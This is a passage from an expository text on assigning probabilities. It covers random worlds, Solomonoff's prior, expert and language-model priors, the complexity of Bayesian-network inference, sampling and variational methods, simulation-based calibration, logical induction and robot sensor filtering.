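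degree of belief = (worlds where the knowledge base and the claim are true) / (worlds where the knowledge base is true)

In the earlier example, Eric has jaundice, and 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis. In a tiny version with five patients, all jaundiced, exactly four have hepatitis. There are five ways to choose the patient without hepatitis and five ways to choose which patient is Eric, so there are 25 worlds. Eric has hepatitis in 20 of them, so the probability that he has it is 0.8. The full method treats "80%" as "approximately 80%" and takes the limit as the number of individuals grows, because the agent seldom knows how many there are.

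The method derives the step from a statistic to an individual instead of assuming it. It also ignores many irrelevant facts. If we add that Eric is tall, or that another patient, Tom, has hepatitis, the probability that Eric has hepatitis is still 0.8. But if we add that nearly all patients with both jaundice and fever have hepatitis, and that Eric also has a fever, that probability rises to 1.

Counting worlds is closely linked to maximum entropy when the vocabulary covers only properties of single individuals, such as "is a bird". The number of worlds with a given set of proportions grows roughly as e^(NH), where N is the number of individuals and H is the entropy of those proportions. So for large N, almost all the worlds that fit the knowledge base have proportions close to those with maximum entropy.

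### When two statistics conflict

An older approach, due to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to find a single reference class, a group whose statistics we can apply to the individual. Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class with suitable statistics. But Eric also belongs to the class made up of himself and all jaundiced patients without hepatitis. This class is narrower than "patients with jaundice", and close to 0% of its members have hepatitis. We could ban such contrived classes, but that doesn't help when ordinary classes have conflicting statistics.

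Suppose Fred has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. Of people with high cholesterol, 15% get heart disease, and of heavy smokers, 9% do. We have no figures for people in both groups. Neither group contains the other, so we can't choose between the figures by preferring the narrower class. Philosopher Henry Kyburg's system returns the whole range from 0 to 1, which is too wide to help a doctor.

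Random worlds can combine two such rates, α and β. Bacchus and colleagues prove that if the individual is the only member of both classes, or nearly so, the degree of belief is:

αβ / (αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β))

Two rates of 80% combine to about 94%, which is reasonable if they are independent pieces of evidence. But Fred's rates combine to 0.0135/0.787, or about 1.7%, although we would expect someone with both risk factors to be in more danger than someone with one. This happens because the formula treats 50% as neutral and any lower rate as evidence against the disease. Suppose we also knew that 5% of the whole population gets heart disease, and that the two risk factors were independent both among people who get it and among people who don't. Bayes' rule would then give Fred a risk of about 25%.

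Bacchus and colleagues don't apply the formula to Fred, and its condition fails for him because many smokers have high cholesterol. But they accept the same pattern elsewhere. If 20% of Republicans and 20% of bankers are pacifists, their method gives a Republican banker a less than 20% probability of being a pacifist. This is defensible only if the knowledge base contains everything relevant, including the general rate if anyone knows it.

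The method also shares a weakness with the principle of indifference, which is that its probabilities depend on the choice of vocabulary. If "white" is the only colour word in the language, an object has a probability of 1/2 of being white. If we define "not white" as "red or blue", the probability falls to 1/3, although we have learned nothing about the object. Bacchus and colleagues call this a serious problem, but they cite a result by Halpern and Koller that essentially every interesting method of going beyond deduction has it. One response is to accept that the choice of vocabulary is prior information, so whoever designs the vocabulary chooses part of the prior.

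A worse defect for a machine that has to learn is that the random-worlds method doesn't generalise from samples, at least in the most obvious representation. If 90% of a sample of birds fly, the probability that a bird outside the sample flies stays at 1/2. A variant called random propensities does learn from samples, but it generalises far too readily. For example, it infers from "All giraffes are tall" that almost everything is tall.

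### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that a machine predicting the next bit of a sequence of 0s and 1s should consider every pattern a computer could produce and give more weight to those with short programs. Suppose a universal computer, one that can run any program, is given a program written by tossing a fair coin. The tosses produce any particular program of L bits with probability 2^(−L). The prior probability of a sequence is the chance that the computer's output begins with it. This is the sum of 2^(−L) over the programs that produce it, leaving out any that extend a program already counted.

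For example, suppose only two programs fit the data so far. One is 10 bits long and predicts a 1, and the other is 13 bits long and predicts a 0. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−13), a ratio of 8 to 1, so the probability of a 1 is 8/9. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any data, and some stop producing output without warning.

No computer can carry out this calculation exactly. Sterkenburg explains why with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that it never learns. At each step, we compute the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and write down a bit to which it gives 1/2 or less. This procedure is a program, so the sequence is computable. No computable predictor can therefore learn every computable sequence. Solomonoff's predictor does, so it can't be computable. We can calculate approximations that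 approach its predictions in the limit, but we can't tell how close they are, and a later approximation may be worse than an earlier one.

The prior also depends on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Any universal machine can imitate any other by using a fixed translation program, so the lengths of the shortest programs for a sequence on two machines differ by at most a constant, though that constant may be enormous. Sterkenburg points out that, for any sequence, the ratio between the probabilities from two choices of machine can be anything.

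*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that the choice of language matters only for short sequences, and that we can lengthen a short sequence by putting our existing scientific knowledge in front of it. But Sterkenburg points out that for any two versions of the predictor, there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that defenders can't combine their two usual replies, which are that the choice of language stops mattering in the long run and that computable approximations can stand in for the uncomputable predictor. No computable approximation behaves in the long run as the original does, so a machine we can build lacks the guarantee that made the prior attractive.

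### Priors from human experts

When no rule gives us a prior, we can ask people who know the subject. Structured expert judgment is a family of formal procedures for doing this. Among them, the mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model" puts the most weight on checking the experts. Each expert answers the questions of interest as well as calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analysts know or will learn during the study.

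The analysts score each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the expert's probabilities were right. Informativeness measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are, so that nobody does well by giving very wide ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy is below a threshold get no weight. With the best choice of threshold, the product is in the long run a strictly proper scoring rule. If two experts have products of 0.3 and 0.1, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If they give an event probabilities of 80% and 40%, the combined probability is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%.

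The results are a strong reason to check experts' accuracy. In 33 professional studies after 2006, 227 of 320 experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, the usual level for rejecting a statistical hypothesis, and about a third scored below 0.0001. But 25 of the studies had at least one expert with acceptable accuracy. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights and another simple average in 26 of the 33 studies. That comparison favors performance weights because it used the same questions to set the weights and test the result. They also did better than equal weights on questions that weren't used to set the weights, but by a smaller margin.

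Good calibration questions are hard to find, and general-knowledge questions can't replace them. In an early study, experts' scores on almanac questions didn't predict how well they did in their own field. For an unprecedented event, there may be no suitable questions, which leaves little evidence for weighting the experts.

### Priors from language models

Language models are a cheaper source of judgments. They are usually used this way for regression, a statistical model that predicts an outcome from several features and gives each feature a coefficient for its effect. With only 20 or 30 cases, the data leave the coefficients very uncertain, so a good prior can help. The researcher describes the problem to a language model and asks it for a likely value and a margin of error for each coefficient.

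In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler and Hellton (2025) asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to propose priors and then to check and reflect on their choices. The models could correctly identify the direction of the associations, but their moderately informative priors were often too confident and agreed poorly with the data.

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help* (Zou and Liu, 2026) reports a more demanding test, comparing such priors with the best standard ones. The standard priors start from the assumption that no feature has any effect. To rule out memorised data, Zou and Liu used 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, after the model's training data ended. With 20 sales to learn from, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's prior reduced the prediction error by 5.8%. In tests on 18 further problems, chosen by a rule fixed in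 advance, its priors clearly reduced the error on six, by 1.7% to 7.4%, and increased it on four, by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four used synthetic data with misleading descriptions. Most of these tests used only this small model, so stronger models may do better.

The models' stated uncertainty was unreliable. Their 95% intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the problem. Errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings and two companies' models, and an average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. Treating the 20 answers as if they came from independent experts therefore produces a prior that is far too narrow.

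Much of the shared error arose because the models gave each feature's effect on its own, while a regression needs its effect with the other features held fixed. Bigger houses have more rooms, for instance, so the price difference that goes with an extra room includes the value of the extra space. Zou and Liu keep the model's central values but use the data to decide how much weight to give them. In a test where the true coefficients were random, so that the model's guesses were bound to be wrong, this reduced the harm to about a quarter of what it was with the model's own margins.

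### When the prior stops mattering

With enough data, very different priors can lead to almost the same probability. A formula from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap makes it easy to see how fast this happens. Suppose each case falls into one of k categories, and s_j of the first s cases were in category j. The probability that the next case is in category j is:

(s_j + λ/k) / (s + λ)

The number λ has the same effect as adding λ imaginary cases, spread evenly over the categories, to the observed ones. In the table, there are four categories, and one of them makes up 70% of the observed cases.

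| Cases observed | Probability with λ = 4 | Probability with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.571 | 0.291 |
| 100 | 0.683 | 0.475 |
| 1,000 | 0.698 | 0.659 |
| 10,000 | 0.700 | 0.696 |

Sterkenburg gives two more general results for a predictor that averages over a list of hypotheses. If one of them is true and has a prior weight above zero, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. If a hypothesis has prior weight w, the predictor's total logarithmic penalty exceeds that hypothesis's penalty by at most −log w, however long the sequence. A weight of one in a thousand therefore limits the excess to 6.9, and a weight of one in a million limits it to 13.8. A weight of zero removes the limit, because the posterior stays at zero whatever the data. Including the true hypothesis in the list matters more than choosing the weights well.

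With little data, the prior's centre and width both matter. Zou and Liu give a formula for the simplest regression, where the features are uncorrelated. Let δ be the distance from the prior's centre to the true coefficient, τ the prior's standard deviation and σ the standard deviation of the noise. If δ² is at most 2τ², using the prior gives a better estimate on average than the data alone at every sample size. Otherwise it helps only up to a sample size of σ²/(δ² − 2τ²). With σ = 1 and δ = 0.5, a prior with τ = 0.4 always helps, while an overconfident one with τ = 0.1 makes the estimate worse on average once there are five or more cases. In the New York test, the language model's advantage over the best standard prior had shrunk to 2.2% at 50 sales and was gone by 100.

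The prior's influence lasts longest when the event is rare. Suppose a system has run 100 times without failing. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success, gives a probability of 1/102 that it will fail on the next run. Someone who started with one imaginary failure in 1,000 runs gets 1/1,100, less than a tenth of that. The system would have to run nearly 10,000 times without a failure before the larger estimate came within 10% of the smaller.

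## Assigning probabilities with limited computation

The event, the evidence, the prior and all the likelihoods together determine the posterior. In the worked example with four groups of objects, it can be computed with a pocket calculator. With a few dozen variables, the same kind of specification may be too long to write down. Even a short specification may define a probability that no computer can calculate in a reasonable time, or at all.

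### The size of the full table

A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of values that a set of variables can take. With n yes/no variables, there are 2^n combinations. Their probabilities add up to 1, so specifying the distribution takes 2^n − 1 numbers. A medical program with 30 yes/no variables for diseases and symptoms would need 1,073,741,823 numbers, and no hospital has enough patients to estimate them.

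A Bayesian network shortens the table by recording which variables depend directly on which. It is a diagram in which arrows run into each variable from its direct influences, called its parents, and no path of arrows leads back to where it began. Each variable has a small table of its own, with its probability for every combination of its parents' values. As Huggins sets out in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013), the probability of a full combination is the product of one entry from each table:

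P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

In a model with four variables (flu, cold, cough and fever), flu and colds can both cause a cough, but only flu causes a fever. The full table needs 15 numbers. The network needs eight: one for flu, one for cold, four for cough (one for each combination of flu and cold) and two for fever. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables. If none of the 30 variables in the medical program has more than three parents, 240 numbers are enough.

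The network saves work by relying on assumptions. It has no arrow from cold to fever, which implies that once we know whether someone has flu, learning whether they have a cold doesn't change the probability of fever. If colds do cause fevers, the network will give wrong probabilities even when the arithmetic is correct.

### How hard the calculation is

A Bayesian network with a short description may still require a long calculation. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so a method that was quick for every network would also give a quick method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. "Quick" here means that running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which for a network is the total size of its tables.

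As Huggins explains, the essential reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let A, B and C be fair coins, and let D be true exactly when the formula "(A or B) and (not-A or C)" is true. Four of the eight combinations satisfy the formula, so D has probability 4/8. With n coins, the probability is the number of solutions divided by 2^n, so it is above 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. For hundreds of coins and a complicated formula, no known method can always tell quickly whether a solution exists. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* shows that even finding the single most likely combination of values is NP-hard.

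Cooper's result is about the worst case over all networks. Many networks are easy to compute with, especially those whose diagrams are close to a tree, and a designer who uses only such networks can calculate probabilities exactly.

In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating a conditional probability is NP-hard for an algorithm without random choices, whether the error allowed is absolute or relative. An estimate has an absolute error of at most ε if it lies within ε of the true probability p, and a relative error of at most ε if it lies between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). When p is 0.001, an absolute error of 0.01 permits any answer from 0 to 0.011, while a relative error of 0.01 permits only answers from about 0.00099 to 0.00101. Dagum and Luby also showed that no fast randomised algorithm usually finds either kind of approximation unless every problem in NP has a fast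 randomised solution, which complexity theorists doubt.

The theorem applies only to error tolerances below 0.5, since an algorithm that always answers 0.5 never has an absolute error above that. It also applies only to probabilities given evidence. Without evidence, a program can estimate an event's probability by simulating the network repeatedly and counting how often the event occurs. About 18,500 simulations give an absolute error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network.

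The difficulty of inference also depends on how extreme the probabilities are. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997), Dagum and Luby state that approximation is NP-hard even with a single observed variable if the tables may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. They also found a fast randomised algorithm for networks without such extremes. Huggins explains the condition it needs using the ratio of the largest to the smallest probability that each value of a variable has across the settings of the variable's parents. The largest ratio in the network must not grow faster than a power of the network's size. If an alarm sounds with probability 0.9 in a fire and 0.3 otherwise, the ratio is 3 for "alarm" and 0.7/0.1 = 7 for "no alarm". The most informative components are the ones that make inference hard, because their ratios are larger. A better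 alarm, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.001, has a largest ratio of 990, and an infallible one has an infinite ratio.

### Probabilities that no program computes

Some conditional distributions can't be computed even with unlimited time. In *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) construct a pair of random quantities between 0 and 1 that a program can sample to any accuracy. But the distribution of the first quantity given the second encodes the halting problem, the question of which computer programs eventually stop. Turing proved that no program can answer that question in general, so no program can compute this conditional distribution. Excluding a few freak observations doesn't help, because any program must fail on a set of observations with a total probability above 0. Unlike Solomonoff's prior, this model is itself computable, and the problem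 arises only when conditioning on an observation.

The result rules out a universal tool for probabilistic programming, in which a user writes a model as a program that generates data and leaves the conditioning to software. But it applies only to observations on a continuous scale. For a discrete observation, a conditional probability is a ratio of two computable numbers. On a continuous scale, each exact value has probability 0, so the ratio would be 0/0 and conditional probability needs a subtler definition. Ackerman and colleagues prove that conditioning is computable if the model supplies a computable conditional density, or if the measurement includes independent noise with a known, suitably smooth distribution. Many models in science and engineering include such noise.

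Even a computable distribution can be infeasible to sample from. Cryptographers use one-way functions, which are easy to apply and hard to reverse. If someone applies such a function to a random string of n bits and publishes the result, the conditional distribution of the string given the result is well defined, but sampling from it would require reversing the function.

### Sampling

The simplest sampling method simulates the whole situation and keeps the runs that match the evidence. In the worked case, a program picks one of the 240 objects at random, generates the reading with the probability for that object's group, and discards the run if the reading doesn't appear. Of 10,000 runs it keeps about 6,600. The share of these in which the object came from group 1 or 2 estimates the exact posterior, 0.694. The typical error is √(p(1 − p)/N) for N kept runs, or about 0.006 here, and halving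 it takes four times as many runs.

This method becomes impractical when the evidence is improbable. If a patient's combination of test results has a probability of one in a million, the program discards all but about one run in a million. Estimating the probability p of a rare event is similarly hard, because the number of runs needed for a given relative error is proportional to 1/p. That number is finite only if p is above 0, and Dagum and Chavez (1993) point out in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that even deciding whether it is finite is NP-hard.

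Markov chain Monte Carlo wastes fewer runs by moving from one hypothesis to another. At each step the program picks another hypothesis at random and compares the two products of prior and likelihood. If the new product is larger, the program moves. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one. In the worked case, the products for groups 2 and 4 are proportional to 76.5 and 39.5. If the program is at group 2 and picks group 4, it moves with probability 39.5/76.5, or 0.52. If it is at group 4 and picks group 2, it always moves. These moves balance when the program spends time in the two groups in the ratio 76.5 to 39.5, which is the ratio of their posteriors. The program doesn't have to calculate P(e), the sum over all hypotheses that makes exact calculation slow, because P(e) cancels out of the comparison.

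If the program can reach every hypothesis, the share of time it spends at each one converges to the posterior, but the guarantee gives no general limit on how long this takes. If the posterior has two peaks separated by a wide region of tiny probability, the program may stay near one peak for days while its output looks stable.

### Variational fitting

Variational inference turns the problem into one of optimisation. The designer chooses a family of simple distributions, and a program searches for the member q that is closest to the posterior. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Writing h for a hypothesis and e for the evidence:

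Σ q(h) log[q(h) / P(h | e)] = log P(e) − Σ q(h) log[P(h and e) / q(h)]

The left side contains the unknown posterior. On the right, log P(e) is also unknown, but it doesn't depend on q, so the program can minimise the distance by maximising the last sum, which contains only q, the prior and the likelihoods. Since the distance can't be negative, that sum is never larger than log P(e).

The method thus guarantees a lower bound on log P(e), and it is often much faster than sampling. But it doesn't show how far q is from the posterior, because the gap between the bound and log P(e) is unknown. If the family doesn't include the posterior, extra computing time can't make q match it.

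A common choice of family treats the unknowns as independent. Suppose the posterior for two unknowns is a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with a correlation of −0.9. The unknowns could be the effects of floor area and number of rooms on a house's price, which are hard to separate using sales data. The best independent approximation has the right centre, but its variance for each unknown is only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 times the true one. Its 95% interval for either unknown contains only about 61% of the posterior probability.

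### Networks trained on simulations

Amortised inference does most of the computation before the real evidence arrives. A program draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates data with that value, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. It then trains a neural network to output a distribution over the parameter given the data, with the logarithmic scoring rule as the penalty. Once trained, the network turns new data into a distribution in a fraction of a second.

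The training works because the logarithmic rule is strictly proper. In the worked case, about 21.1% of the simulated readings come from group 1, so an output of 0.211 for that group gives the lowest average penalty. The designer needs a simulator but no formula for the likelihood, which is a great advantage in fields such as epidemiology, where simulators are complicated.

The network reaches the exact posterior only with unlimited simulations, enough flexibility to represent the answer and training that finds the best weights. A real network's answer is not guaranteed to be accurate for any particular input. Training lowers the average penalty over the simulated data, so errors on rare cases have little effect on training, and errors on data that the simulator never produces have none.

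### Checking the computation with simulated data

Since these guarantees leave so much open, a user needs a way to find out whether a program's output really is the posterior. When the exact answer is too expensive to calculate, simulation-based calibration offers a partial check. Talts and colleagues proposed it in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018). It has five steps:

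1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate data from the model with that value.
3. Run the inference program on the simulated data and take, say, 99 independent draws from the posterior it produces.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws lie below the value from step 1. This count, from 0 to 99, is the value's rank.
5. Repeat the whole process 1,000 times and plot the ranks.

Given the simulated data, the value from step 1 is a draw from the exact posterior. If the program is correct, its 99 draws come from the same distribution, so the original value is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. The ranks should therefore be uniform, apart from chance variation.

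The shape of a bad plot helps identify the error. *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025) explains that a hump in the middle means the program's posteriors are too wide, and a U shape means they are too narrow. The variational approximation to the house-price effects would produce a clear U. About 390 of every 1,000 original values would fall outside its 95% intervals, compared with the 50 expected from a correct program. The check takes little computation for an amortised network but requires 1,000 full runs of a slow sampler.

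A faulty program can pass this test if it ignores the data and always returns the prior. Its ranks are uniform because the original value and the 99 draws all come from the prior. A later refinement catches this fault by ranking a quantity that also depends on the data, such as the likelihood of the simulated data under each value. The original value produced those data, so its likelihood tends to be higher than that of a random draw from the prior, and the ranks cluster near the top. Errors can also cancel if the program overestimates on some data sets and underestimates on others. Another refinement draws the test values from the posterior for the real data, to check the program on data sets similar to the real one.

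No refinement of this kind can detect a wrong model, because the simulation and the inference share the same assumptions. Suppose the sensor in the worked case produces the reading with probability 2/10 for group 2, not the specified 9/10. The simulation also uses 9/10, so the ranks are uniform and the program outputs 0.694, while the right answer is 50.5/99, or about 0.510. Only readings from the real sensor could reveal the mistake.

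### Claims that already follow from what is known

A program that stops a long calculation early is uncertain about a result that its information already determines. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes this from uncertainty about facts we haven't observed, using the example of a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. If the output depends on a coin toss we didn't see, we have to look at the coin. If it depends on whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd, we could find the answer by thinking, without observing anything new. This second kind is called logical uncertainty, and it also includes uncertainty about an unproved theorem or the safety of a cipher.

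The usual probability axioms ignore limits on computation. They require that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally certain of the digit. If the digit isn't a 7, the claim that it is must have probability 0. An agent that obeys the axioms can therefore never give the claim 10%, although that is the sensible figure for someone who hasn't calculated the digit. The argument that violating the axioms exposes an agent to a sure loss also ignores limits on computation.

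Decision theory has the same problem. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a certain payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Standard theory's only recommendation is to calculate the digit and then choose, which no real agent could do. If nobody can predict the digit better than chance, taking the 0.6 is surely reasonable.

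An agent needs probabilities before anyone has proved that A implies B. The obvious repair, requiring P(A) ≤ P(B) only after such a proof, gives no help in assigning them.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answer this with an imaginary stock market. Each day the reasoner sets a price for a share in every mathematical claim. A share pays $1 if its claim is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for that claim, as in the betting definition. A slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved statements. On day n, for example, the list might contain every statement that can be proved from the standard axioms of arithmetic in at most n characters.

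A trader is a program that issues buy and sell orders each day to profit from the reasoner's mistakes. Its running time on day n may grow no faster than a fixed power of n. We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth and falsehood that is logically compatible with the list published so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a fixed limit and its possible gains have none.

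Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears, and then gains 50 cents on each new share. Traders can also profit without knowing which claims are true. If someone has proved "φ or ψ", and a share costs 20 cents for φ and 30 cents for ψ, then ten shares of each cost $5 in total and must be worth at least $10, even if nobody ever proves either claim on its own.

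A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits its prices. This criterion is weaker than the sure-loss test because it considers only betting strategies that a limited program could find. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, describes logical induction as a partial solution to the problem and states the theorem that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover of this kind.

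The algorithm behind the theorem lists all the permitted traders, gives each a budget so that it can't overspend, and combines their orders into those of a single firm, with less weight on traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most a tiny amount that day. For such prices to exist, each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. If the claim is "The price of this claim is below 50 cents", a trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other would leave no stable price. A continuous trader must reduce its buying gradually before it starts selling, so there is a price at which it does neither.

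Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the single criterion. Each price converges, because otherwise a trader could profit by repeatedly buying when it was low and selling when it was high. In the limit, the prices obey the probability axioms, with 1 for every provable claim and 0 for every refutable one. Claims that can be neither proved nor refuted have limiting probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

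The prices also come to reflect patterns before those patterns are proved. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. For each n, the claim "The output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down but may take longer than the age of the universe to check. Even so, the price of the nth claim on day n tends to 1 as n grows. If the digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, the price of "The nth digit of π is a 7" on day n tends to 0.1.

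All of this holds only in the long run. A logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days, so the criterion doesn't constrain the probability it gives to a particular claim today. We also can't calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for any claim and any threshold below 100%, a day after which the claim's price must stay above the threshold if the claim is provable. We could then decide whether any claim is provable, which no program can do for arithmetic. If the claim were provable, we would eventually find a proof. If it weren't, its price would settle below 100%, so we would eventually see it below some threshold after the day computed for that threshold.

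Computing even one day's prices takes an impractical amount of computation, because the algorithm works through an ever-growing list of traders and searches for prices that satisfy them all. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves describe its running time as "abysmal". The algorithm also can't focus on a particular claim that someone cares about. It remains useful as a theory, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it as a precise account of how a limited agent might estimate whether another program will cooperate when the relevant proofs are incomplete.

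### Towards versions that can run

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues suggested taking a narrow field and a few fast traders, and using standard optimisation to find approximately stable prices. They left open whether this would work. Later work has mostly changed the problem to make it easier.

Oesterheld and colleagues replace the prices with a series of decisions. In each round, their agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. Its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and may reject it only if the rewards fall far enough short of the predictions. Suppose the agent can choose in each round between a reward equal to a new, distant binary digit of π and a known reward x. The hypothesis "take x" always predicts its reward correctly. The hypothesis "take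 the digit", which predicts slightly less than 1/2, yields more than that on average. The agent must therefore come to expect, and obtain, the larger of 1/2 and x. Agents with limited computing power can meet this standard, but it too concerns learning over many rounds. They add that no theory could give us, in practice, the odds to offer on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

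Other work examines which claims a market can price at all. A bet on a digit of π can be settled by calculation, but some claims can be neither verified nor refuted by any finite check. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) shows that testing such a claim on ever larger ranges of numbers can give the wrong answer. For example, "Some whole number is at least as large as every whole number" is false, but for every t it is true of the whole numbers up to t, because t is the largest of them.

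*A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) limits an agent's reasoning to a fixed depth of hypothetical steps, in which the agent supposes that a statement is true and also supposes that it is false. With the depth fixed, the search for consequences no longer grows exponentially. The paper leaves to future work how much depth a given application needs.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a preprint, is the most direct attempt to use traders on current AI systems. It tests language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Each trader can combine only a few logically related claims in a bet, such as a statement and its negation, or the same statement in two formats. When the number of claims per bet is fixed, a program can search for a sure profit in polynomial time, whereas deciding whether a whole set of probabilities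 is coherent is NP-complete. Before training, traders could make up to 0.15 per unit staked, and the largest profits came from the 7-billion-parameter model on facts it was uncertain about.

Dragonevskiy then trained models with the trader's profit as a penalty. Profits on negations fell about a hundredfold, but half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. The penalty allows this, since a model that gives 0.5 to every statement and its negation leaves the trader nothing to exploit. Adding a penalty for poor calibration prevented the collapse without reducing accuracy on the tasks. At 7 billion parameters, however, most answers were close to 0 or 1, which also avoids sure losses, even when the answers are wrong.

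## From sensor readings to probabilities

Applying Bayes' rule in a robot requires knowing how its sensors err, such as how often a sonar shows 5 metres when the wall is 4 metres away. A designer can write down these likelihoods for a simple sensor, but nobody can do so for a camera image with millions of pixels. Developers instead train a neural network on labelled images and treat its outputs as probabilities.

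### A sonar with a known error

In *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque represent a robot's beliefs as a set of possible situations, each with a weight. A situation is one way the world could have started, together with everything that has happened since. When a reading arrives, we multiply each situation's weight by the probability of getting that reading in that situation. The robot's degree of belief in a claim is the share of the total weight that belongs to situations where the claim is true. The random-worlds method works the same way, except that it gives every world an equal weight.

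*Reasoning about Probabilities in Dynamic Systems using Goal Regression* (Belle and Levesque, 2013) gives the example of a robot facing a wall. The distance to the wall is a whole number of units from 2 to 11, and each distance starts with a weight of 1/10. The sonar's error is −1, 0 or 1, with probability 1/3 each. Suppose the sonar reads 5 and then, before anything moves, 6.

| Distance | Starting weight | Weight after 5 | Belief after 5 | Weight after 5 and 6 | Belief after 5 and 6 |
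|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/10 | 1/30 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/10 | 1/30 | 1/3 | 1/90 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1/10 | 1/30 | 1/3 | 1/90 | 1/2 |
| All others | 7/10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1/10 | 1 | 1/45 | 1 |

The belief that the wall is at most 5 units away starts at 4/10, rises to 2/3 after the first reading and falls to 1/2 after the second. This calculation is Bayes' rule, with the starting weight as the prior, the sensor's 1/3 as the likelihood, and the total weight after the first reading as P(e). The beliefs after the first reading are the prior for the second. Multiplying the two likelihoods is correct only if the errors in the two readings are independent given the distance.

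The effect of a second reading also depends on how the sensor's errors are distributed. If the sonar had shown 5 twice, the second reading would have changed nothing, because this sonar is equally likely to show 5 from 4, 5 or 6 units away. One sensor in Bacchus and colleagues is right half the time and off by one in each direction a quarter of the time. With that sensor, a first reading of 5 would result in a belief of 1/2 that the distance is 5, and a second would raise it to 2/3.

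If the sonar had shown 5 and then 8, every weight would be zero and the belief would be undefined. Under the error model, no single distance can produce both readings, so either the model is wrong or something moved. A designer can avoid the division by zero by giving every reading at least a small probability at every distance.

### Moving and sensing in turn

Motion has errors as well. The robot now gives distances 5 and 6 a belief of 1/2 each. Suppose it tries to move one unit towards the wall, but its wheels carry it 0, 1 or 2 units with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. It can end up at distance 4 by moving one unit from 5 or two units from 6, so the belief in 4 is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8. The move spreads the belief from two distances to four, with 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 for distances 3, 4, 5 and 6. A new reading of 3 would rule out 5 and 6, leaving 1/4 for distance 3 and 3/4 for distance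 4.

Robots find their position by repeating these two steps, and engineers call a program that does this a filter. The best known, the Kalman filter, assumes that the starting belief and all the errors follow normal distributions. The belief then stays normal, so the program stores only its mean μ and variance σ². Each move adds the variance of its error to σ². If the sensor's error has variance s², a reading z changes the mean to (zσ² + μs²)/(σ² + s²) and the variance to σ²s²/(σ² + s²). For example, if the belief has mean 4 and variance 4, a reading of 6 from a sensor with error variance 1 moves the mean to 5.6 and cuts the variance to 0.8.

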